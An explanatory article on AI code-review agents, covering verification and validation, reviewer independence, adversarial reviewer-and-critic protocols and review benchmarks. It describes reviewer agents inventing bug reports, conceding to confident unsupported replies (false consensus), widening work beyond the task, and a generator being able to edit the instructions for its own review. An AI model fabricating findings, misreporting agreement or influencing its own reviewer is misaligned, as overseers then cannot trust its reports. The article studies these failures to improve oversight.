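# AI review agents and the human verification of generated code

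## What do code review, verification and validation each check?

In AI code review, an AI system examines a proposed change to a computer program and either reports the defects it finds or approves the change. Programmers have reviewed one another's code for decades, but now the author and the reviewer may both be AI systems. Teams are turning to AI review because of the volume of code they have to check. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a practitioner who reported that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Few people can read that much code closely in a week. Whether AI review can replace human review or only add to it is an open question, and the answer depends on what each kind of review checks.

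### From request to release

A large language model is a neural network, trained on a large body of text, that can produce and analyse both ordinary language and code. A coding agent is such a model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a test, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits the work or the run ends. The generator is the agent or model that wrote the code under review. A review agent is an AI system that reads the code, sometimes runs it, and reports defects or approves it.

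Developers usually submit code changes as a pull request, a set of changes for others to review before it joins the main code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. Someone opens an issue, a short description of a fault to fix or a feature to add. A developer creates a separate line of work called a branch, edits the code there, and opens a pull request with a title, a summary and a link to the issue. Automated checks build the program and run its tests. Reviewers then read the change and approve it, reject it or ask for revisions. If they ask for revisions, the developer adds edits to the same pull request and the reviewers look again. After approval, the branch merges into the main code, from which the team makes its releases.

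The automated checks catch failed builds, failed tests and some simple coding faults. People still judge whether the design makes sense, whether the next programmer will understand the code, and what else the change might break. Much of this has little to do with bugs. Kamalı and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,400 changes that reviewers prompted in two open-source projects. Three quarters of those changes made the code easier to maintain, and one quarter concerned what the code did.

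### Verification, validation and a dose calculator

Standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2005) distinguishes verification from validation. It defines verification as providing objective evidence that software conforms to its requirements and to the applicable standards and conventions. Validation provides evidence that the software solves the right problem and satisfies its intended use and the needs of its users. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) keeps this distinction and lists review, inspection and testing among the methods for both. Code review can therefore provide evidence for either, depending on what the reviewer compares the code with.

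(Usage is looser than this. The 2005 text also carries an older definition of validation, the evaluation of a system against its specified requirements, so the word alone does not settle which check somebody performed.)

Suppose a children's ward wants a program that calculates the dose of a drug from a patient's weight. The correct dose is 10 micrograms per kilogram, but the written requirement mistakenly says 10 *milligrams* per kilogram, up to a maximum of 500 milligrams. A milligram is a thousand micrograms. A program that meets this requirement passes verification, but it fails validation because it returns a dose of 200 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child who should get 0.2 milligrams.

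A generator's first draft might have three faults: it treats the typed weight as text instead of a number, adds 10 to the weight instead of multiplying by 10, and omits the 500-milligram ceiling. The compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run, rejects the first fault, at least in a language that enforces the distinction between text and numbers. The test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs, catches the second because the draft returns 30 for a 20-kilogram patient instead of 200. But the tests won't reveal the missing ceiling unless one of them uses a patient heavier than 50 kilograms. A reviewer who compares the code with the requirement can see that the ceiling is missing.

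None of these checks reveals the wrong unit, because the code matches the requirement, though a reviewer who happens to know the drug might object. In a user trial, a nurse enters 20 kilograms, compares the result with the ward's dosing chart and finds a thousandfold difference. The error could have been found earlier. IEEE calls for verification and validation to run alongside development and to cover the requirements themselves, so a pharmacist could have caught it before anyone wrote code.

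Verification also requires a statement of what the code should do, and pull requests often lack one. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of 333,001 GitHub pull requests in which 34% had an empty description. A reviewer of such a change can still find a crash or a clumsy loop, but may not be able to tell whether the change does what was intended.

### The test oracle

IEEE defines a test case as a set of inputs, execution conditions and expected results. Testers call the source of the expected results the test oracle. For the dose calculator, the oracle was the written requirement, which is why the dangerous program passed its tests. More tests based on that requirement would not have helped. Having the generator write the tests as well as the code doesn't help either, because the same misinterpretation of the requirement can end up in both. Ferris and Bonilla cite evidence that models also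 write less accurate tests when the prompt contains incorrect code.

An oracle can be something other than a requirement. For reused software with missing documentation, IEEE suggests building a small separate model of the function and comparing the outputs, or running the new program against the old system. IEEE warns that errors in the model can mask similar errors in the software, and that faults hidden in the old system may pass unnoticed into the new one. On the ward, a second program built from the same faulty requirement would produce exactly the same results as the first, but a comparison with the old dosing chart would immediately expose the error.

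Ferris and Bonilla's case study shows the same problem in a working system. An operator with no formal software training ran a healthcare practice's platform, which coding agents had written. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so a check that never ran wasn't counted. "I don't trust a test just because it passes", the operator said, and the remedy was to recreate known failures and confirm that the tests failed. This is a good way to find out whether a test can detect a given fault, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody has thought of.

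### Independence

A wrong oracle is most dangerous when the author and the checker share it. Engineers therefore ask that the people who check software be separate from those who make it, so that one mistake does not affect both. IEEE divides this independence into three parts.

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own tools, or test shared tools for faults that could hide errors in the software. Aircraft and car projects have a much more formal version of this, called tool qualification. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation does the checking. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without first getting the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so nobody can divert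 the money when the schedule slips.

Few projects have full independence. According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require it where failure could kill people or cause grave loss. NASA's *SWE-141*, a requirement in the US space agency's software handbook, requires independent checking, with separate funding and management, for human space flight and some other projects. Where less independence is required, a company may use its own staff, preferably people who did not write the code. IEEE warns that these checkers may overlook an error because they share the assumptions or development environment that hid it from the developers.

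IEEE wrote the categories for organisations of people, but they apply fairly well to review agents. On the healthcare platform, the review agent had no access to the conversation in which the first agent had written the code, which gave it some technical independence. However, both agents came from the same family of models, and Ferris and Bonilla accept that the agents may have shared blind spots.

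The way a review agent gets its instructions can weaken managerial independence. The code-hosting platform GitHub sells a review agent, Copilot code review, which teams can direct with written instructions stored next to the code. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent reads those instructions from the branch under review rather than from the main code, so that a team can try out new instructions before merging them. This is useful, but it also means that a pull request can change the instructions for its own review, so a generator that writes a pull request can influence how its code is reviewed.

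### Detection rate and precision

Reviewers can miss real problems or report problems that do not exist. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents warns that the agent may do both, and that it may miss problems especially in large or complex changes. Missed problems lower the detection rate, also called recall, which is the share of real defects that a reviewer finds. False reports lower precision, which is the share of reported defects that are real.

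Suppose two hypothetical reviewers each check the same 100 changes. Twenty of the changes contain one defect each, and the other 80 are sound. Each reviewer either flags a change as defective, correctly or not, or lets it pass.

| | Reviewer who flags freely | Reviewer who flags rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes flagged | 18 | 5 |
| Defective changes passed | 2 | 15 |
| Sound changes flagged | 32 | 1 |
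| Sound changes passed | 48 | 79 |
| Detection rate | 18 of 20 = 90% | 5 of 20 = 25% |
| Precision | 18 of 50 = 36% | 5 of 6 = 83% |

Equally skilled reviewers can get different results because they have different thresholds for reporting a suspected defect. A reviewer who reports every suspicion will catch most defects but raise many false alarms. Reporting only near-certain defects leads to few false alarms, but many defects are missed. The same reviewer can often shift between these results by changing the threshold. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't show this tradeoff, and neither does the share of defects caught or the share of reports that are correct when given alone.

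Precision also depends on how many of the changes are defective. Suppose only 10 of the 100 changes were defective and the first reviewer behaved as before, flagging 90% of the defective changes and 40% of the sound ones. It would make 9 true reports and 36 false ones. Its detection rate would still be 90%, but its precision would fall from 36% to 20%. A precision figure measured on a collection of known bugs may therefore overstate a reviewer's precision on mostly sound code.

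### Adviser, filter, sole approver

Whether false alarms or missed defects matter more depends on the review agent's role. When the agent is an adviser, it comments and a person decides. Copilot works this way by default. It leaves comments, and its reviews do not count towards the approvals that a project requires before merging. Microsoft's training page *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* describes the role as "advisory". False alarms are the main problem in this role because they take up the time of the person who reads them, whereas that person can still catch a defect the agent misses.

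An agent used as a filter examines each change first, sends defective ones back to the author, and leaves the rest for a person to review. The healthcare platform worked roughly like this. After a change went through the tests and the review agent, the operator tried it in a private copy of the system, and nothing reached the real system without the operator's approval. The operator judged the program by using it and did not read the code. In IEEE's terms, the operator did much of the validation, and agents and tests did most of the verification. The clearest failures came in backups, audits and automated repairs, which nobody could judge by trying out a page.

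GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that an AI reviewer can be the sole approver of a pull request. If an administrator turns the feature on, Copilot's approval counts towards the required number just as a colleague's would, so in a project that requires one approval, Copilot's is enough. No person then checks for defects Copilot missed before the code is merged. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, which would let them exclude the files that hold the agent's own instructions. Any new edit to the pull request cancels the approval.

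The dispute over AI review is about using AI as the sole approver, which lets a team substitute it for a required check. An AI adviser or filter only supplements that check. GitHub calls for careful human review alongside Copilot's in its application card, but its settings allow a project to go without human review.

A review agent that supplements human checks has to be worth the resources it uses, and finding a few defects that people missed may be enough for that. An agent that replaces a human check has to meet a higher standard. IEEE gives such a standard in its advice on reused software, which lets a project replace a prescribed verification task only if it can show that the replacement satisfies the same criteria. By that standard, a team that wants to drop the human check has to know what the check was for and how well people perform it, and then produce evidence that the agent does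 the same job, which takes more than showing that it finds many defects.

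## How does an adversarial review work, and does the disagreement help?

A review agent that reads a change once may miss a defect or report one that isn't there, and another agent might correct either mistake. In an adversarial review, at least one agent, called a critic, is told to refute either the code itself or another agent's conclusions about it. Commercial tools already use a mild form of this. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product in which several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel and then check the reported bugs to filter out false alarms, while a person still decides whether to approve the change.

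Researchers have tried stronger forms of adversarial review in which agents argue over each finding, hoping the argument will expose what a single reading overlooks. But the agents may also talk each other into the same mistake, and then their agreement looks like confirmation.

### A reviewer, and a critic of the reviewer

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) presents a protocol for three agents. A generator writes the code, a reviewer examines it, and a critic examines the review.

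The generator first writes a complete version of the code, which stays frozen while a reviewer and a critic discuss it. The reviewer receives the code and the original request word for word. It looks for bugs, logic errors and unusual inputs that the code mishandles, then either approves the code or requests changes. The critic, a fresh instance of the model, gets the same material plus the review, and judges whether every reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees with the review, the reviewer revises it and the critic examines the new version. This inner loop continues until the two agree on a review or have gone through five rounds.

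The generator then edits the code to address the faults listed in the agreed review, logs the change, and submits the new version for another inner loop. Approval of an old version doesn't carry over. The process stops only when the reviewer finds no flaw in its first review of a version and the critic agrees immediately. Qiu and Gill froze the code so that the agents wouldn't rewrite it together while still disagreeing about its faults.

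Under IEEE's categories, the critic has some technical independence because it took no part in writing the code. But Qiu and Gill used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for all three roles, and the agents all worked from the same request. If the agents had reviewed the ward's dose calculator, the critic would have had no more reason than the reviewer to question the milligrams.

### Ten tasks out of 105

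Qiu and Gill compared the protocol with five simpler arrangements on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. One was an earlier design, MARS (Multi-Agent Review System). In MARS, three reviewers work without seeing one another's output, and each gives a verdict, a confidence score and reasons. A fourth agent, the meta-reviewer, weighs the reasons and makes a single decision. The table converts the published pass rates into numbers of tasks.

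| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks passed, of 105 | Hard tasks passed, of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 81 (77%) | 35 |
| Generator reviews its own code | 1 | 81 (77%) | 35 |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 81 (77%) | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 79 (75%) | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 86 (82%) | 39 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 91 (87%) | 43 |

(One passage of the paper credits MARS with 85%, but the table of results and the five-point gaps in the text both fit 82%.)

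The reviewer and critic together passed only ten more tasks than the generator alone and five more than MARS. At a pass rate of 77%, one arrangement's count would typically shift by about four by chance on a different set of 105 similar problems. The comparison is more reliable than this suggests because all six arrangements faced the same problems, but a difference of five tasks is still weak evidence for ranking one design above another.

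The arrangements also differ in how often the generator revises its code. With one or two separate reviewers, it edited the code once. MARS allowed two rounds. Under the reviewer-and-critic protocol, the generator had to keep revising until a version passed without discussion. Qiu and Gill did not test a single reviewer that had to approve the code again after every edit, so some of the ten tasks may be due to repeated revision rather than to the critic.

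### Self-review and separate review

Surprisingly, a separate reviewer did no better than self-review on LiveCodeBench. Qiu and Gill say self-review fails because the critic and the generator are the same model and make the same mistakes. But their separate reviewer was also the same model. It had no memory of writing the code, which made no difference on these problems.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of that memory more directly. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them, either in the session that had produced them or in a fresh one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which is twice the product of detection rate and precision divided by their sum, and is high only when both are high. The hypothetical reviewers in the previous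 section would score 51% (the one who flags freely) and 38% (the one who flags rarely).

Fresh-session reviews scored 28.6% and same-session reviews 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the same session was clearly worse, at 21.7%, mostly because it added false reports. Song originally reported a significant advantage for the fresh session over a single self-review, but withdrew that claim in the revised paper because the advantage came from one of three runs and Song could not verify the records of another.

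A larger comparison favours the separate reviewer, at least when that reviewer can run the code. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of organising checks with seven coding models. It used about 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 real GitHub issues in Python projects from SWE-bench Verified. In some designs the generator had to recheck its own work before finishing. In others a separate critic started without seeing the generator's conversation, worked in the same copy of the system, ran its own checks and sent its findings back for repair.

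Averaged over the seven models, self-checking changed the share of Terminal-Bench tasks they solved by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the design. A separate critic added 5.9 to 9.5 points. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the best form of self-checking added 6.2 points and the best critic added 6.6. But that form of self-checking cost about 1.5 times as much as no checking, while the critic added almost nothing to the cost.

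In one task, the generator had to write a pattern that picks out dates from certain lines of a log. It tested the pattern, found it correct and declared the work done. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address instead of after it, and the pattern missed the date. The generator used that example to fix the pattern, which then passed.

This is good evidence for a separate critic that runs code. It is weaker evidence for separation alone, because Zhang and colleagues used one inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the critic for all seven generators. The critic therefore usually differed from the generator in model as well as point of view.

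The two lines of research also reach different conclusions about repeated reviews. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved rose from 62.7% with one round of criticism to 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four, which supports the suspicion that persistence explains some of Qiu and Gill's gain. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, found that extra rounds of questions and answers raised the detection rate by eight points but produced 62% more false reports. Once reviewers had run out of real errors, they began to invent new ones or criticised the conversation instead of the work. Song counted reports, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted tasks solved after repair. A generator that can run code may be able to dismiss a false report with little effort, but a person reading a list of comments has to investigate each one.

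### False consensus

LiveCodeBench scores only the finished program, so Qiu and Gill tested the reviews separately by running the inner loop alone on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real pull requests from GitHub. Another model compared the agents' comments with human reviewers' comments to produce an F1 score. This score can count a valid comment as a false alarm if no human reviewer made it.

The reviewer and critic pair had the lowest F1 of the four arrangements, at 0.457. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two separate reviewers 0.503. Adding a critic made the reviews worse, and Qiu and Gill examined individual cases to find out why.

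In one case the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three hedged suspicions. The critic, whose job included removing false reports, accepted all of them and added another speculative bug. The judging model marked three of the final review's five comments as fabricated. Critics trained specially to find bugs, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, have also tended to nitpick.

The other case went in the opposite direction. The reviewer approved the pull request, but the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code. The critic conceded, and the final review left out the bug. MARS, whose reviewers don't communicate with each other, caught the same bug.

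Qiu and Gill use the term false consensus for this kind of agreement, which doesn't rest on evidence. They blame the protocol, which pushes the two agents to converge, so either can end a dispute by sounding sure. Someone who saw only the outcome would think two agents had independently approved the code.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, found something similar inside the models. They asked several agents factual questions and studied cases where one agent gave up its answer because all the others agreed on a different one. In tests on four small and medium-sized open models, the agents that gave in still carried internal traces of the reasoning behind their original answer. The questions were not about code, but the result suggests that an agent's saying it agrees is a poor guide to whether the opposing argument was good.

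To fix the protocol, Qiu and Gill kept the agents and changed their instructions. The critic, which previously had to agree or disagree, could now agree, disagree by citing code that contradicted a reported bug, or raise a concern that it couldn't back with code. If it raised such a concern, the reviewer had to find code that either confirmed the bug, and keep the report, or refuted it, and drop the report, so a confident tone was no longer enough. The reviewer also had to include any bug that it had missed and the critic had found, which deals with the case where the real bug vanished.

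With the new instructions, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of any arrangement. However, Qiu and Gill tested the rule on the same 100 pull requests whose failures they had studied to write it, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The rule also applies mainly when the agents disagree. If the critic accepts the reviewer's hedged suspicions, the reviewer's instructions are to keep them all.

### The same protocol on real issues

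Qiu and Gill also ran the protocol on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, this time with agents that could use tools. It resolved 376 issues (75.2%), against 363 for MARS (72.6%) and 358 for the generator alone (71.6%). The agents still used the older instructions with two verdicts. They also reviewed a written plan before any code existed, a step that MARS lacked, so planning may account for part of the improvement. The protocol used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as the generator alone.

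Two issues show how the discussion can help or hurt. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, had a bug where clearing a chart also erased settings that hid some of its labels. Both alone and under MARS, the generator added code to restore the settings afterwards, and both patches failed the hidden tests. In the reviewer-and-critic run, the reviewer made the same mistake at first. The critic objected, and the generator changed the reset so that it preserved the settings. That patch passed and was less than half as long as the others.

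The astronomy library Astropy needed one new option for writing tables. The generator alone added it in 24 lines and passed. In the reviewed run, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related reading function separately. The question was reasonable but unrelated to the issue. The critic didn't dismiss it, the generator rewrote more of the module to address it, and the patch failed. The protocol has no rule requiring the agents to check whether a concern is within the task's scope.

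### Refute-or-Promote

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used disagreement to discard false reports of security flaws in existing software. Such reports now burden the volunteers who maintain the software. According to Agarwal, the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program, closed its reward scheme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

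The process starts with several agents searching different parts of a program. Each has to explain why its own finding might be wrong. Every candidate flaw then goes through four stages:

- **Stage A.** One agent argues that the flaw is real and two argue that it isn't. The opponents see the claim but not the case for it, so that the advocate's framing doesn't steer them. The candidate goes forward if neither opponent can refute it from the code and the advocate has a plausible argument.
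- **Stage B.** Two advocates face three opponents, who receive different amounts of information. One sees the whole discussion so far, one sees only the claim, and one, a stronger model, gets a selective summary.
- **Stage C.** An agent runs the software to find out whether the flaw occurs. A candidate with a strong argument but no confirmation can continue provisionally, but Agarwal's rule is that nobody reports a flaw without a confirming test.
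- **Stage D.** A critic from a different model family examines a short summary of the candidate. Models from one family may share mistakes, a problem that Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, investigated separately.

Agarwal cites Song's work on fresh sessions as direct support for withholding context, but Song has since withdrawn the comparison with self-review that Agarwal relies on.

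Over 31 days and seven targets, the agents produced about 171 candidates and rejected about 135 of them, or 79%. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates, and Stage B removed about 42% of the rest. But the protocol changed during the work, and Agarwal assigned many of the rejections to stages afterwards. On the last two targets, after the protocol had settled, the agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

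A high rejection rate shows that the filter is strict, but not that it is accurate. Agarwal has outside confirmation for many of the surviving candidates. Four received entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, and maintainers accepted other fixes. The rejected candidates had no comparable check, and Agarwal did not measure the detection rate. One experienced person ran the whole project, choosing the targets and overruling the agents when necessary. Agarwal also did not run an ablation, which removes one component at a time to see what each contributes.

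### Unanimous and wrong, twice

The compulsory test came out of a failure in an early campaign on OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. Agarwal deployed more than 80 agents, which reported a serious flaw. Ten agents assigned to review it, including a senior one acting as arbiter, all confirmed it. The flaw would have required the software to respond differently in two situations. Another agent, which had not seen the discussion, compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses were identical, so the flaw did not exist.

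All the reviewers relied on an assumption that ordinarily holds but was false in the case that mattered. More reviewers with the same assumption would have added votes for the same error. Some of the reviewers had been told to attack the finding, but that didn't help either.

The agents made the opposite mistake with lcms2, a library that manages colours in images. In their fourth round of review, they unanimously rejected a candidate flaw on the grounds that no realistic input would trigger it. Agarwal overruled them and assigned another agent to look for a more plausible way for the fault to arise, which it found. The flaw was real, and the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards institute, now lists it with links to the patches.

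Agarwal concludes from these cases that agents' unanimity in accepting or rejecting a claim should not by itself raise anyone's confidence. Two anecdotes can't establish how often unanimous agents are wrong, but they do show that an instruction to refute guards only against accepting false claims. When the opponents in Refute-or-Promote reject a real flaw, the process depends on a person to notice.

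### What a critic adds, and what only running the code adds

*Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026) includes the kind of ablation that Agarwal's work lacks. It describes a system that looks for flaws in mobile phone network software. The search alone produced 62 false reports. An agent that compared each report with the written specification cut that to 19, and an agent that tried to confirm each remaining report by running the software cut it to 12. The system found the same 15 of 22 known flaws at every step.

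*ABSENTIA* (2026) reports a similar experiment on web applications whose code fails to check whether a user may see a page or change a record. A step that tried to disprove each finding removed a third of the reports and raised precision from 40.5% to 50.8%, with almost no loss of real flaws. However, an automated verifier produced those precision figures, and the sample that a human expert checked was too small to confirm the improvement.

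In both systems the critique step made reports more trustworthy without finding more flaws. That helps with false alarms but not with missed defects, since a critic that only refutes reports can't catch a bug that nobody reported. Qiu and Gill's critic is also told to look for missed bugs, and it found the real cause in the matplotlib case, but their experiments don't show how often that happens.

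Telling a reviewer to do more can also make it reject more correct code, even when the instruction isn't adversarial. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six models to judge short programs, first with a verdict alone and then with an explanation and a proposed fix. After correcting errors in the benchmark's labels, Farrag found that the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. They missed about 1% of the buggy programs either way. The longer instruction was still useful because, when the models correctly rejected a program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests.

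Zhang and colleagues also varied the critic's instructions. Some critics worked from the task's requirements alone, while others also had to examine the generator's assumptions and claims. Neither approach was consistently better. Both kinds of critic could run code, which may have mattered more than their instructions.

Running the code can settle a dispute that reading cannot, as it did for OpenSSL. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes by giving the same reviewers different evidence about 122 patches by a coding agent, 90 of them defective. When GPT-4.1 received organised but unchecked notes on what each patch changed and might have left out, it rejected 69% of the defective patches but also 62% of the sound ones. With the results of the official tests instead, it judged all 122 correctly. Five of the six reviewers caught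 more defects and rejected fewer sound patches with test results than with notes.

The official tests also determined which patches counted as defective, so the reviewer in effect had the answers. Guo and colleagues therefore present the result as an upper bound. A team reviewing new code has no such tests and must write its own. Guo and colleagues also had a model write tests, and kept only those that failed on the code before the patch, which shows that a test can at least detect the original fault. Patches that still failed such a test were defective 82% of the time, and patches that passed were sound only 30% of the time. About three quarters of all patches in the set were defective, so neither result changed the odds by much.

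A test can also confirm something false. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, one test seemed to prove that the library leaked information, but it had detected the result of its own calculation. Agarwal then added a rule that tests must measure the behaviour of the software under review, not their own.

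## How many real defects do review agents find?

Nobody knows how many defects a real pull request contains, so researchers calculate a review agent's detection rate against a list of known defects. The rate depends heavily on how they build that list. Detection rates published in 2026 range from under 10% to almost 80%, and differences between the agents and between the lists both contribute to that range.

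### What goes into the answer key

The easiest answer key to collect is the set of comments that human reviewers left on old pull requests. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), the collection on which Qiu and Gill tested their reviewer and critic, uses this kind of key, so it can count a valid comment as a false alarm if no human reviewer made it. Such a key can also contain nitpicks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that code authors accept some unhelpful comments for social reasons, so even an accepted comment may not mark a real defect.

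Researchers can instead plant bugs, as Song did, so that they know what the reviewer should find. Security researchers often do this by undoing a fix, which brings the old flaw back, and presenting the result as a new pull request. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, object that this centres the change on the lines that somebody later repaired. Natural flaws are often less conspicuous. One of their cases comes from Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A change made one part of the program expect a new way of numbering tables, but a caller elsewhere still used the old numbering. To see the flaw, a reviewer has to look at code that the pull request didn't touch.

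A better answer key lists bugs that surfaced after release, each traced back to the pull request that introduced it. These bugs occurred naturally and mattered enough for somebody to fix them. The key still omits every bug that nobody has noticed yet, and the tracing can identify the wrong pull request.

### CR-Bench-v2

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, built a key of this kind at the software company Nutanix. They started from SWE-bench, in which each entry pairs a reported issue in an open-source Python project with the patch that resolved it. They processed each entry as follows:

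1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the issue and the patch and discards cases that a more careful review could not have prevented, such as requests for new features.
2. A standard command, git blame, shows which earlier edit last changed each line that the patch modifies. GitHub's records link those edits to pull requests.
3. The entry stays only if all the lines lead to a single pull request.
4. Claude Opus 4.5 writes a short description of the bug and labels its type, impact and severity.

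Of the 500 entries in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench, 174 remained. They come from 11 projects, and 63 are from the web framework Django. In one Django entry, a function that turns web addresses into links measured an address after decoding its special symbols, then used that length to cut the undecoded text, which left stray letters outside the link. The review agent receives the pull request that introduced this mistake and has to spot it.

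Pereira and colleagues use two metrics. The known-defect detection rate is the share of pull requests on which at least one comment identifies the known bug. The usefulness rate is the share of all comments that identify the known bug or make another valid point. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) separately sorted every comment into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise.

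They tested four models in two setups. In the single-pass setup, the model reads the change once and writes its review. In the Reflexion setup, it then rereads the change alongside its own review and looks for bugs it missed. The model can't run code or use other tools in either setup. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial review agent. The table gives averages over the three judges.

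| Review agent | Known defects found, single pass | Known defects found, Reflexion | Useful comments, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist (own setup) | 8.1% | n/a | 78.0% |

The best agents found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist found about one in twelve, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments could be satisfied without knowing how many defects it missed.

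The usefulness rate is also much less reliable than the detection rate. For Gemini Code Assist, it ranged from 58% to 98% depending on the judge, while the detection rate stayed between 7.5% and 8.6%. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered even more. GPT-5.4 rated 99% of GPT-5.2's single-pass comments as useful under the main instructions, which discouraged it from calling a comment noise, but 35% under instructions that asked it to be "generous but honest". Human judges disagreed too. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments, each pair gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of them.

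The stronger models found a larger share of high-severity defects than of medium-severity ones. With Reflexion, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones, while GPT-5-mini found 48.8% and 26.0%. Both still missed more than half of the high-severity defects, which broke core functions or had more serious effects. The two smaller open models showed no clear difference between the two severity levels.

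The detection rate of a third applies only to the bugs that remained after the first step. Pereira and colleagues describe that step as removing bugs that a reviewer could not infer from the change, but their instructions to the model were looser. They asked it whether the patch fixes a bug that an earlier change might have introduced, and they showed it the issue and the fix but not the original pull request. Some of the 174 bugs may therefore have been practically impossible to spot at review.

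The tracing is another source of error, since git blame shows who last edited a line, who may not be the person who broke it. Yang, He and colleagues traced bugs in a similar way for their own benchmark, then had a model check whether each blamed change had introduced the bug, which removed 37% of the pairs. CR-Bench-v2 has no such check, so some of the bugs its agents missed may not have been in the pull request. The filter probably raises the measured rate and bad tracing lowers it, but nobody has measured either effect.

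### c-CRAB

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) went back to human comments in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* but changed how they score a match, because comparing the wording works badly. In one example, a human reviewer and OpenAI's Codex both noticed that a function would crash on a malformed keyboard layout, yet a standard measure of shared phrases scored their comments zero.

The c-CRAB benchmark replaces each human review comment with a test. A model writes a test that fails on the code the reviewer saw and passes on the code after the author addressed the comment. To score a review tool, the researchers have a coding agent revise the pull request using the tool's comments, then run the test. A pass means the tool's comments led the agent to fix the problem the human reviewer raised. The researchers kept a test only if the coding agent could pass it using the original human comment. Of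 1,313 comments, 234 remained, on 184 pull requests. Human reviewers therefore score 100% by construction, so the benchmark can't show whether people review better than agents.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues tested four products as they stood in early 2026.

| Tool | Comments made | All 234 tests passed | 42 tests that run the code | 192 tests that inspect its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% | 38.1% | 30.7% |
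| Devin Review | 1,344 | 24.8% | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% | 38.1% | 19.8% |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% | 38.1% | 16.1% |

Together the four tools passed 97 different tests, or 41.5% of the total. The number of comments matters when comparing the tools, as it did for the two hypothetical reviewers with different thresholds. Claude Code passed 75 tests with 1,336 comments, and Codex passed 47 with 324.

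Most of the tests search the source code for a particular change instead of running the code, so a reviewer can find a defect and still fail by suggesting a different fix. In the analytics program PostHog, a pull request limited a field to 200 characters. A human reviewer asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code also noticed that 200 characters might be too few, but suggested a higher limit or a note in the documentation. It failed because the test checked for the unlimited type.

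c-CRAB is therefore better read as a measure of how often a tool leads to the fix a particular human wanted. Agents have other concerns. They commented more than people did on unusual inputs and missing tests, and much less on design, documentation and ease of maintenance. Two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% of them useful, so a low pass rate doesn't mean that the comments were bad.

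### What newer models change

CR-Bench-v2 appeared in November 2026, but the strongest model tested on it, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025. Yang, He and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested newer models on CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Half of the pull requests contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge, and the other half contain a bug that surfaced afterwards. The agents ran in the command-line version of GitHub's Copilot, where they could read the whole project and execute code. They ranked their comments by severity, and a bug counted as found if one of the first five comments identified it.

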